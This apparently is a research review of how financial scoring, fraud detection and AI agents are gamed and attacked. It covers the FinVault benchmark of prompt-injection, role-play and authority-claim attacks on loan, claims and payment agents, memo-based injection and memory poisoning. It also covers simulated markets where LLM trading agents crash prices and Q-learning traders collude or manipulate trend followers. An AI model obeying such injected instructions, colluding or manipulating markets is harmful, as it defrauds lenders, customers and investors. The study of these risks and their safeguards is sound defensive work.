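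The researchers first recorded normal behaviour, then offered random payments for single actions to find out how easily people could change each one. The number of texts people sent was 49 times more responsive to payment than the number of people they called during working hours. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

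They then compared two payment rules. The standard rule used the actions that best predicted a characteristic when nobody had a reason to change them. The robust rule used the measured costs to predict how people would respond, and gave less weight to actions that were easy to fake. For income, it reduced the penalty per outgoing text by nearly three-quarters and ignored incoming texts, but kept most of the reward for making calls.

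Some participants knew only what the app was trying to guess, while others also saw the formula. In an example from the online appendix of Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), the standard income rule paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts sent and plus 5 for every ten calls made. Compared with normal weeks, people who saw this rule made about 14 more calls a week and sent about 18 fewer texts. People who had to guess made about five fewer calls and sent 12 more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. None of these four changes is statistically clear on its own. Across all the rules, however, 75% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when people saw the formula, compared with 38% when they didn't.

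The table shows each rule's typical error (the root mean squared difference between what it paid and what it should have paid given the person's real characteristic), averaged over all the characteristics:

| Rule | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. If a lender had switched to the robust rule when it disclosed the formula, error would have risen by only 9.3%. The gap between the two disclosed rules is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021), although the gap for income alone could be.

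The errors are large compared with the average payment, which was less than $4. Phone use explained under 3% of the differences in income, so a flat payment to everyone would probably have been only about 1% less accurate than the income rule, even if nobody had gamed it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that anticipating gaming helps, but not that these rules were worth using. The researchers' model of behaviour predicted the robust rule's error well, but it predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, far above the actual error.

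Real borrowers might game more than the study's participants, who earned about six cents for ten extra calls and had only a week with each rule. A borrower could gain a whole loan and has months to find out what works. A lender would also need to measure how much gaming costs borrowers rather than guess. When Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments, the costs implied by the predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs.

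### Evading a fraud detector

A card thief who wants a payment to look legitimate can choose the shop, the amount and the time, but can't change the cardholder's past spending, which the bank also sees. Suppose the cardholder usually spends about $40 at a time, and the thief wants a $900 laptop. Six payments of $150 would each look less unusual, but they wouldn't buy the laptop, and the higher number of payments that day would also look suspicious.

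Methods for fooling image classifiers can alter any pixel, and researchers have often borrowed them to test fraud detectors. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021) adapted such methods to fraud data. The attacks could change only the fields that a fraudster can edit, the changes had to be hard for human reviewers to spot, and the method had to account for fraud being rare in the data. But the study assumed that the attacker had the detector's training data, which few real fraudsters would have.

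*FRAUD-RLA* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking program based on what a card fraudster can do. The program tries payments and learns from the results which kinds get through. This was the most effective attack on card-fraud detectors in the study's experiments. The result suggests that fraud detectors, like secret credit rules, can reveal their weak points through their decisions.

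However, learning this way costs a real thief money. If a program needed 300 declined payments to find a weakness, and banks blocked each stolen card after three, the thief would use up 100 cards before making a profit. A criminal group with thousands of stolen card numbers might accept that loss, but someone with one stolen wallet wouldn't have enough cards.

Attacks on credit models face similar limits. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example that a loan applicant can't claim a negative salary. Fields also have to agree. If an applicant reports a loan of $12,000 over 12 months without interest, the monthly payment has to be $1,000. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) notes that few attacks on this kind of data respect such relations, and that manual checks may stop some of those that do.

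A detector's score in a robustness test depends heavily on what the test lets the attacker change. A test that includes impossible payments can make a detector look weaker than it is, while one that lets the attacker change only the amount can make it look safer. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for fraud and credit-risk models, was designed to study this dependence and rejects any single attack score that ignores it.

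### Errors that appear late or never

A bank usually learns that a payment was fraudulent when the cardholder complains. Some cardholders notice within hours, others only when they read a monthly statement. The fraud looks like an honest payment until they report it and the bank investigates.

Suppose customers report 40% of frauds within a month and the rest over the following three months. If the bank retrains its model on last month's payments and treats every unreported one as honest, it mislabels 60% of the latest frauds. When thieves have just found a new trick, the model may learn that payments using it are mostly honest. Waiting four months for nearly complete labels gives the thieves four months to use the trick. Labels for loans can take even longer, because a borrower may make payments for a year before defaulting.

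A model can also wrongly reject applicants who would have repaid, and the lender can't detect this error from its own loan records, which cover only the applicants it approved. Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 35 of them (5%) default. If 90 of the 300 rejected applicants would have defaulted, the model was good at finding bad risks. If only 15 would have, the rejected group was no riskier than the approved one, and the lender turned away 285 people who would have repaid.

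Banks can also fail to notice when a fraud model blocks an honest payment. The customer may use another bank's card instead, and the first bank may count the blocked payment as a fraud it prevented. Banks can find such mistakes by letting a small random sample of rejected payments through, but they have to pay for the fraudulent ones.

Gaming makes the gaps in the data worse. In the example with unequal costs, an unsound borrower who games cheaply gets a loan, and the default eventually shows up in the records. A sound borrower with a score of 610 who can't afford to raise it to 630 is rejected, so the records never show whether they would have repaid. Retraining on the approved loans can teach the lender to distrust people who game, but it can't identify the applicants the lender wrongly rejected.

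### Bank models during the pandemic

Credit and fraud models can also fail when nobody is trying to mislead them. In the spring of 2020, many people who had always paid on time lost their income, while others began buying nearly everything online. A fraud model that treated a sudden burst of online shopping as suspicious would have raised more false alarms. British credit data also became less informative because lenders let customers postpone payments without recording them as missed.

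In August 2020, the Bank of England surveyed firms about their machine learning models. More than a third of the banks reported that the pandemic had hurt model performance, according to Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits*, which also notes that such models tend to do badly in new situations. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* reports that the 26 banks that replied held around 88% of UK bank assets. Six insurers also replied, too few to represent their sector.

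The survey doesn't show how much money the banks lost, and the Bank of England wrote that more research was needed to judge how much the affected models mattered. The banks were also reporting on their own models only about five months after the first lockdown. So many payments had been postponed that a lender could hardly have known by then whether its credit model still predicted defaults, so a bank that reported no problem may not have seen one yet.

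### LLM agents that handle loans, claims and payments

An applicant dealing with an LLM agent may not need to change a score, because they may be able to persuade the agent instead. In Hardt and colleagues' framework, gaming then takes only the effort of writing a message.

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in 31 simulated workplaces based on real regulatory cases, such as approving personal loans, reviewing insurance claims and checking international transfers. The agents could use tools and change database records. The researchers defined 107 weaknesses, such as approving a loan without a required check, and attacked each one in eight ways, for 856 attacks in total. Some attacks told the agent to ignore its instructions or to play a role in which the rules didn't apply. Others claimed authority, appealed to the agent's sympathy, or hid a request in code. *FinHarness*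 (2026), which reuses FinVault's cases to test a safety layer, lists fabricated documents and manipulated collateral among those cases.

Many chatbot tests look only at a model's words. FinVault also checks the agent's tool calls and the resulting state of the database, so it can detect a loan that an agent approved while claiming to follow the rules. The results for seven of the ten models were:

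| Model | Credit | Insurance | Payments | All attacks | Weaknesses exploited at least once |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-Max | 41.3% | 65.2% | 41.1% | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 26.1% | 50.0% | 34.8% | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 12.0% | 36.6% | 21.4% | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.2% | 26.8% | 17.9% | 23.6% | 55.1% |
| Gemini Flash | 12.5% | 11.6% | 31.2% | 23.6% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.7% | 5.4% | 6.2% | 7.4% | 20.6% |
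| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.7% | 4.5% | 8.9% | 6.7% | 26.2% |

The last column probably matters most, because a dishonest customer who fails with one story can try another. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safer than Claude Haiku 4.5, although slightly more of the individual attacks on Sonnet succeeded. Yang and colleagues say the Claude models had low rates because they separate the operator's instructions from the customer's text more clearly and tend to ask for clarification before acting on an ambiguous request. This caution might also slow down honest customers, which the attack success rate doesn't measure.

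Yang and colleagues suggest that insurance agents were easier to mislead because claims leave more room for judgement than loans, which depend on numerical thresholds. This is plausible, but their data only weakly support it because the credit results cover much more than lending. Their list of scenarios includes an insurance claims agent, an investment adviser and a money-laundering analyst under credit, and the published credit rates match that list's total of 184 attacks.

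The researchers also tested guard models, which read requests and flag the ones that look like attacks. They used 107 honest requests to measure false alarms:

| Guard model | Attacks caught | Honest requests flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.1% |

Llama Guard 3 flagged honest requests more often than attacks. Llama Guard 4 would be hard to use in a busy bank, although Yang and colleagues consider it the most practical of the three. If one request in 100 were an attack, out of every 10,000 requests it would catch 61 of the 100 attacks and flag about 2,960 honest requests, so about 98% of its alarms would be false.

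The models tested in FinVault are older than the best ones available in December 2026, and newer models may resist these attacks better. But FinVault's attackers didn't study a particular agent and adapt to it, as a criminal group could. Every attack reached the agent as the user's own request, but outsiders can also attack an agent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that make payments, warns that an attacker can hide instructions in the memo attached to a cryptocurrency transfer, or corrupt an agent's memory so that its behaviour changes gradually over many sessions.

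FinVault also counts every successful attack equally, whether the agent reveals a customer's details or sends money abroad. A bank would have to weigh each attack by how much it could cost and whether anyone could undo it.

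## Simulated markets in which many agents react alike

A trading agent that misreads a headline loses its owner's money, but if thousands of agents misread it at the same moment, their orders can also move the price and harm people who never used an agent. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June that agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all respond in the same way to similar prompts, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee returned to the subject in November, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

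Ordinary backtests can't measure this danger, so researchers build simulated markets in which the agents' own decisions help set the price.

### Three models and one headline

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena first measured how three LLMs trade a single position. GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash each received 108 short market reports, three times each, and had to buy, sell or hold in response. Each report gave recent prices for Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon Mobil and described a holding of 300 shares that the model had either just bought or held at a 3% loss. The price had moved between −6% and +6% in the past five minutes. Half of the reports contained an unsourced headline that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

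With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time. Each sale covered all or nearly all of the 300 shares.

Without the headline, the models behaved differently. Luna never traded. DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if its position was already losing money, and did so in 89% of cases after a 6% fall. Gemini sometimes bought after a fall if it had just opened its position, but sometimes sold if the position was already losing money.

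Changing the news event made little difference. When a profit warning or the chief executive's resignation replaced the investigation, DeepSeek still sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20. A prompt modelled on trading teams, with analysts' summaries and a risk manager's advice, gave similar results.

The Emulex press release made all three models sell everything, but they reacted differently to other real hoaxes that Wang and Saxena replayed. DeepSeek and Gemini sold at least 90% of the time after the 2013 AP tweet and after a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna nearly always held both times, usually explaining that the news needed confirmation. A model can therefore hold after news of a dramatic public event and still sell on a plausible story about one company.

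Memory of a past event can make a model look more careful than it is, but it wouldn't help against a new hoax. In the main test, the AP tweet said "the President" instead of naming Barack Obama, and Gemini sold 96% of the time. With Obama's name restored, it sold 28% of the time, and most of its other replies identified the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax.

### How the simulated market works

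Wang and Saxena then let up to 800 agents trade one share for a simulated hour. The share's fundamental value, meaning what it is really worth, is always $100 in the main tests. Every second, the price changes by:

λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + a small random amount

Here λ is the price impact of each share traded. It starts at $0.0004, so a sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. It can rise up to fivefold when the price has been volatile over the past minute, to reflect how buyers became scarcer as volatility rose in the 2010 flash crash.

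The market also contains "value traders", who buy below $100 and sell above it. For every dollar the price is below $100, they buy 80 shares a second. Steady selling therefore pushes the price down until the value traders buy as fast as others sell:

fall below $100 ≈ shares sold per second / 80

Each agent manages 300 shares and decides every 240 seconds, about as long as the released version of TradingAgents takes to make a decision. The agents don't all decide in the same second. Their probabilities of buying or selling depend on the recent price change and their own gain or loss, as Wang and Saxena measured in the first experiment. When an agent sells, it sells its whole position in one order.

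One of three shocks arrives after ten minutes:

- *Fake headline*: the story about an SEC investigation reaches about 14 in 15 agents. With no agents in the market, nothing happens.
- *Large sale*: an outside seller sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The formula gives a fall of $2.50, and the simulated price falls 2.6%.
- *Outside crash*: a seller sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, or 733 a second. The formula gives $9.17, and the simulated price falls 9.2%, much like the market in May 2010.

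Wang and Saxena call a fall of at least 5% below fundamental value a flash crash. They ran each setting 50 times.

### How many agents cause a crash

With 100 DeepSeek agents, the fake headline caused a flash crash in only 2% of runs. The share rose to 30% when there were 150 agents and to 92% when there were 200. Every run with 300 or more agents crashed, whichever of the three models the agents used.

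Three hundred agents own only 90,000 shares, fewer than the outside seller in the large sale, but speed also matters, and they sell within four minutes instead of ten. According to the formula, the price should fall by about $5.80 if 400 agents sell 112,000 shares in 240 seconds. It fell by 9.6% on average, probably because some of the 300-share orders arrived close together and each order moved the price further once the market became volatile.

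The price recovered within minutes, but the agents had already sold at low prices. When there were 400 agents, their owners lost 5.2% compared with investors who kept their shares.

Agents could also cause a crash without an attacker. During the large sale, 300 DeepSeek agents turned a 2.6% fall into a flash crash in 94% of runs, because they sold once they were losing money. It took 800 Gemini agents to cause crashes at a similar rate. Luna agents had no effect because they don't react to prices alone.

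DeepSeek agents also deepened the outside crash. Instead of falling 9.2%, the price fell 13.8% when there were 200 of them, 17.3% when there were 400 and 23.7% when there were 800. With 800 Gemini agents, the fall was 11.6%.

Some of these figures are uncertain because each probability comes from only nine answers. When Wang and Saxena resampled the answers, the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents usually stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%. But the crash rate for 800 Gemini agents during the large sale ranged from 0% to 100%.

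### Which safeguards worked

Wang and Saxena tested four safeguards:

- *Fast halt*: ordinary code freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually steep fall within one minute.
- *Hard limits*: an agent can't hold more than 300 shares and must stop trading once it has lost 3%.
- *Second-source check*: an agent ignores a headline until another source confirms it.
- *Exchange pause*: as under a US rule for large stocks, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

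With 400 DeepSeek agents, the average deepest falls below fundamental value were:

| Safeguard | Fake headline | Large sale | Outside crash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second-source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Fast halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
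| Fast halt, hard limits and second-source check | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The fast halt was effective against all three shocks because it stopped most agents before they could sell. Hard limits kept agents from selling into a long fall, but 6% of the headline runs still crashed, because the agents sold before they had lost anything.

The second-source check stopped the false headline completely but did nothing about falling prices. It also had to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, as it might if a second outlet copied the story, 88% of runs crashed. Adding the fast halt and hard limits prevented all of these crashes.

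The exchange never paused trading in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' sales arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price. In the outside crash, the exchange paused trading about twice per run, which prevented only part of the extra fall.

Stop-loss orders made crashes far worse. Wang and Saxena's hard limits stop an agent from trading after a 3% loss, whereas a stop-loss sells the agent's shares. With stop-losses at the same 3% level, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales lowered the price, which triggered other agents' stop-losses, and those sales triggered more. The fast halt didn't prevent this in the outside crash, because stop-loss orders bypassed it.

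The fast halt sometimes stops trading unnecessarily. In an hour without a shock, 400 DeepSeek agents triggered an average of 0.6 halts and 400 Gemini agents triggered 2.4. A less sensitive setting reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

A halt could also trap investors in a share whose value has fallen. To test this, Wang and Saxena lowered the fundamental value by 8%. Without safeguards, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who held the share. With the fast halt and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. But the simulated value traders know the new value, while real investors may take days to agree on one.

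Faster models would not solve the problem. When DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute, they deepened the outside crash to 35.9%.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The simulated share is so thinly traded that selling $12 million of it over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. With twice as many value traders, 200 agents never caused a crash after the headline, but 400 always did. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run.

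Wang and Saxena's comparison of the 1,500 simulated agents to about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts makes the danger look closer than it is. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of one company's shares, whereas the average agentic account holds about $1,700 in total. Matching the 1,500 agents' holdings would take about 27,000 average accounts, or 18% of the total, with all their money in one company. Even in the thinner market, matching the 300 simulated agents would take about 5,400 such accounts. That many customers might own the same popular small company, but probably not with all their money.

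The agents also act unusually close together in time. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, but 600 agents still crashed it in 97%. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400.

Making the agents less alike had a similar effect. Wang and Saxena gave them five investor personalities, such as a long-term saver and a day trader. The headline then crashed the market in only 4% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents, but still crashed it in every run with 400. The personalities also made the outside crash worse in runs with Luna. Luna agents didn't normally react to falling prices, but as momentum traders they sold when prices fell, so 400 of them deepened the crash to 12.7%.

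The agents are much simpler than most published designs. They see one headline and a few prices, and can't look for other reports. A system that searches for confirmation might hold more often. Wang and Saxena let Luna make live decisions after the headline to check whether their fixed probabilities distorted the results. With 200 agents, nine of ten runs crashed, the same as with the fixed probabilities. This supports using fixed probabilities, but it doesn't show how a full trading team would behave.

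Other assumptions make the simulated market safer than a real one. Its value traders never run out of money or doubt that the share is worth $100, whereas many buyers in the real market withdrew in 2010.

The fast halt may also work less well in practice than in the simulation. The simulated price normally moves so little that a fall of roughly 16 cents within a minute triggers the halt, and a single agent's sale lowers the price by 12 cents. Real thinly traded shares often move more than this without any news, so a useful halt would have to tolerate larger falls. Still, the fast halt and hard limits together remained effective when Wang and Saxena tripled the random price changes.

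### When agreement makes prices more accurate

Agents that react alike can also help a market if their information is right. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measured how similarly seven LLMs trade, then tested both cases.

The models traded in 64 situations that varied in fair value, price trend, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, the researchers removed the part of its trades that the gap between price and fair value could explain, then compared the remainder across models. The remainders were more similar between pairs of models that did better on general tests. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference.

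This matters because similar errors don't cancel out. If N agents have unexplained trades with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as more agents join. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so ρ was about 0.48. Even an unlimited number of such agents would remove only about half of the variance.

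The link with capability is less certain than the reported statistics suggest. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so one unusual model affects six of them. A weak model that answers erratically would also seem different from all the others.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a share whose fair value rose from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Agents received a roughly accurate signal of this value. The price stayed closer to fair value as LLMs replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When LLMs made all the trades, the price differed from fair value by an average of about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model. Gemini did better because it placed larger orders when the price differed from its signal.

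Shared misinformation reversed the benefit. In every round, all agents read eight comments claiming that the fair-value signal was 25% to 30% too high and telling them to use a lower figure. When only LLMs traded, the price error rose to five to seven times its level with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

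This supports Wang and Saxena's finding that a shared false story can make many agents dangerous. It doesn't show that more capable models do more harm, because the researchers tested only three models this way and filled each market with copies of a single model. Similarity between different models therefore did not affect the result.

### Less herding than finance professionals

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion about herding, a narrower kind of behaviour. They define it as ignoring private information to follow other traders, so two agents that sell because they read the same headline aren't herding.

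Hansen and Lee used LLMs to repeat an experiment in which 32 finance professionals had traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader could see earlier trades and received a private signal that was right 70% of the time. In two versions of the experiment, LLMs followed their own signals in 61% and 97% of decisions, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. The LLMs never herded in these tests, according to the detailed results in Hansen and Lee (2026), an update with the same title.

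But ignoring other traders can be a mistake. In one round, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only the signal's accuracy and reasoned that a bad signal would make the asset worth 30. The earlier purchases suggested that most other traders had received good signals. Including those purchases raises the expected value to 83, so the model should have bought even after a bad signal.

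When given guidance on making the most profitable decision, the LLMs herded in 47% of decisions. Hansen and Lee expect financial firms to adapt models in a similar way, so the lower rate of herding without such guidance may not last in commercial use. The four models they tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, are also now old.

Much of the contrast with the flash-crash experiment comes from where the agents get their information. In the herding game, each trader has a separate signal, so traders who trust their own signals over the crowd bring new information into the market. Some of their errors cancel out, which can steady the market. In Wang and Saxena's market, nearly every agent receives the same headline, so agents that trust their own information over the crowd can help cause a crash.

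### Withdrawals from a fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank (ECB), compared LLMs with a simple form of reinforcement learning called Q-learning. The researchers simulated a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could either withdraw or stay. Withdrawing pays 1 immediately. The fund earns more for those who stay when the economy, measured by θ, is stronger, but it must sell investments at a loss to pay those who leave. If W investors withdraw, staying pays:

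2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

When θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody leaves but only 0.79 if 29 others do. An investor should therefore do what the others do, and this holds for θ from 0.5 to roughly 0.77. Everyone should leave when θ is lower than that and stay when it is higher.

A Q-learning investor keeps an estimate of what each choice is worth and updates it after every round:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff

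The researchers then added a risk that the fund would fail and pay nothing, while keeping the average return the same. The Q-learning investors began to withdraw even when the economy was strong. Suppose θ is 0.8 and an investor correctly estimates that staying is worth 1.6. Five failures in a row cut the estimate to 0.94, below the 1 it would get by withdrawing. Such a run is likely over thousands of rounds. The investor then withdraws and seldom tries staying again, so it may never correct its estimate. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, call this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which burned itself once and then avoided even cold stoves.

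The LLM investors, all copies of DeepSeek R1, calculated the average return and were almost unaffected by the risk of failure. But when either staying or leaving could make sense, they disagreed despite identical instructions. Some expected the rest to stay, while others prepared for the worst. They became more consistent when each received a slightly different private signal about the economy, because they then all followed a similar rule for when to withdraw.

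Copies of one model therefore don't always act alike. The fund game has two reasonable answers and gives the investors no reason to expect one over the other. A report of an accounting investigation is a much clearer reason to sell, so the agents in Wang and Saxena's market mostly did the same thing. The ECB study used only one LLM, and its prompt included the exact payoff formula, which real investors never have.

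### Bubbles without false news

Prices can also become unstable without an attacker or an outside shock. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 LLMs in a game where six agents repeatedly forecast the price of an asset. Their forecasts determine the price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the asset's dividend, and the 1.05 reflects a 5% interest rate. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, the fundamental value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so an optimistic forecast nearly comes true.

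At first, each market contained only copies of one model. Five of the 15 models produced bubbles, with prices above 300 for at least three periods. Four of these, including o3 and Qwen3-14B, did so in every run. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at or very near 60. The other seven avoided bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased. In the original experiment, groups of people formed bubbles in five of six runs.

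Some of the stable results may reflect memory of the original experiment, which was published in 2008 and which several newer models recognised. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes referred to the price formula, although the formula was not in its instructions.

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) found similarly large differences between 14 models that placed orders in an auction. The asset was worth 14, and the price stayed almost exactly there with DeepSeek V3 but was typically off by about 11 with Llama 3.1 70B. The newer Llama 3.3 70B was almost as accurate as DeepSeek V3. Changing the prompt to discourage or encourage particular trading biases made bubbles smaller or larger. A result from one model and one prompt is therefore weak evidence about LLMs in general.

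These games reward agents for anticipating other agents, whereas the simulated market of Ross and colleagues gives agents a signal of the fair value and lets them trade towards it. This difference probably explains why LLMs steadied prices in that market but sometimes inflated them in the games.

Using a variety of models doesn't reliably prevent instability. Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market, and bubbles appeared in about half of the 50 runs, although only two of the models had formed bubbles on their own. In other markets, where five agents were copies of Qwen3-14B, both GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash stopped forecasting a price of 60 and followed the trend because their original forecasts were earning too little. Wang and Saxena's market, which had 200 agents divided among three models, still crashed in 92% of headline runs.

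*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that agents need independent environments, not just different underlying models. This could mean dividing the agents into groups that don't react to the same events. That would be hard in a stock market, where everyone who trades a share sees the same price.

*Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) describes a simulation that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building. They will compare LLM-based portfolio managers with rule-based ones and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. Because these managers will divide money between investments, the project could show whether trouble spreads from one asset to another, which simulated markets with a single share can't. BIS listed the project as ongoing on 4 June 2026, and there seem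 to be no published results as of early December.

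## Simulated markets in which agents learn to exploit others

The agents in those markets did most of their damage by accident. An AI trader can also learn to profit at other people's expense, because training for profit reinforces any behavior that raises profit, including weakening competition or misleading other traders.

Economists first saw this in simulated product markets, where simple learning programs set prices for rival sellers. Without communicating, the programs came to charge more than they would under competition and punished any seller that undercut the others (see the survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, 2026). *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether AI traders would do the same in a financial market.

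### Q-learning in a few steps

Their traders use a fuller version of Q-learning than the fund investors in the ECB study. Each trader keeps a table of estimates, one for every combination of a state and an action. The state is what the trader knows: the asset's true value now, and its value and price in the previous period. The action is the size of its order. In each period, the trader:

1. looks up the current state;
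2. usually places the order with the highest estimate, but sometimes a random one, which happens often early in training and almost never at the end;
3. sees its profit and the next state, and updates one entry in the table.

The update is:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the next state)

The last term lets a trading program learn that an order that is profitable now can leave it in a state where it earns less later. The program has no information about its rivals or how the market sets prices.

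In each period of the main simulations, two AI traders know the true value of a new asset. Noise traders buy and sell at random. "Information-insensitive" investors ignore news, buying when the price is below its long-run average and selling when it is above. A market maker sees the total of the AI and noise orders and sets the price.

### Why smaller orders can pay more

Suppose an asset usually worth $10.00 is worth $11.20 this time, only two traders know it, and every 100 shares they buy raise the price by a cent. If they compete, each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises to $10.80, and each makes $1,600. If each buys only 3,000, the price rises only to $10.60 and each makes $1,800. But if one of them buys 4,500 while the other still buys 3,000, the first makes $2,025 and the other makes $1,350.

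People would normally need an agreement to stick to the smaller orders. With little random trading and many information-insensitive investors, the AI traders had no agreement but still earned about 10% more than competing traders would, or about three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel could make. This profit came at other investors' expense. Prices also became less accurate because the AI traders' orders revealed less of what they knew.

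### Punishment triggered by prices

In that market, the traders used the previous price to detect and punish aggressive trading. If the price had moved only moderately towards the asset's true value, both placed small orders. If it had moved a lot, which suggested aggressive trading, both placed large orders for a period or two, and both earned less.

Dou and colleagues tested this by interfering with trained traders. When they forced one trader to place a larger order, that trader earned more in that period, but both then traded aggressively and earned less. An outside order that moved the price only slightly caused no reaction, while three larger ones caused reactions of similar size, as expected from a trigger. When they removed the previous price from the traders' memory, the extra profit disappeared, which is the best evidence that the punishment sustained it.

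The traders learned this strategy by trial and error, not by reasoning about each other. Early in training, large orders seemed best. Once both traders placed them regularly, profits fell, and through occasional random choices the traders found that small orders earned more after a moderate price move. Small orders then made moderate price moves more common, which reinforced the habit.

Punishment works only if a trader can tell from prices what the other trader did. Heavy random trading hides the other trader's actions, and so does a shortage of information-insensitive investors. When such investors are scarce, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders it sees. Informed traders then have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, so random trades account for most of the price movement.

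### A shared learning bias

The AI traders still made extra profits where punishment was impossible, because of a bias much like the "hot stove effect" in the ECB study. If noise traders happen to buy heavily just as a trader places a large buy order, the price jumps, the trader loses money, and it stops placing large orders. If the noise traders sell instead, the trader overrates large orders, but it keeps placing them until the average result corrects its estimate.

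Bad luck hurts large orders most, so both traders end up too cautious, which has the same effect as collusion. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and use "artificial intelligence" for collusion sustained by punishment.

The table compares three of their simulated markets, with profits and losses in the model's own units:

| Information-insensitive investors | Random trading | Mechanism | Profit per AI trader | Who lost money |
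|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Many | Light | Punishment | 54 | Information-insensitive investors (108) |
| Many | Heavy | Learning bias | 54 | Information-insensitive investors (88), noise traders (20) |
| Few | Moderate | Learning bias | 0.54 | Noise traders (1.08) |

With many information-insensitive investors, collusion was strongest when random trading was very light or very heavy. At moderate levels, prices were too noisy for punishment to work well but not noisy enough to create a strong bias.

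A smarter rival would disrupt one of the two mechanisms more easily than the other. When the researchers forced one trader to be aggressive in the market with heavy random trading, it earned more and the other trader did not react. So each trader was missing a profit that a better algorithm could have taken.

### Leading trend followers into losses

The same researchers later gave AI traders the ability to plan ahead. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) describes how such traders could coordinate to manipulate "positive-feedback investors", who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

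*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) outlines a scheme that begins when several informed traders buy aggressively at the same time. The price rises, trend followers buy, and the price rises further. The informed traders then sell together, and the price falls back. The same scheme works in reverse, starting with sales that push the price too low.

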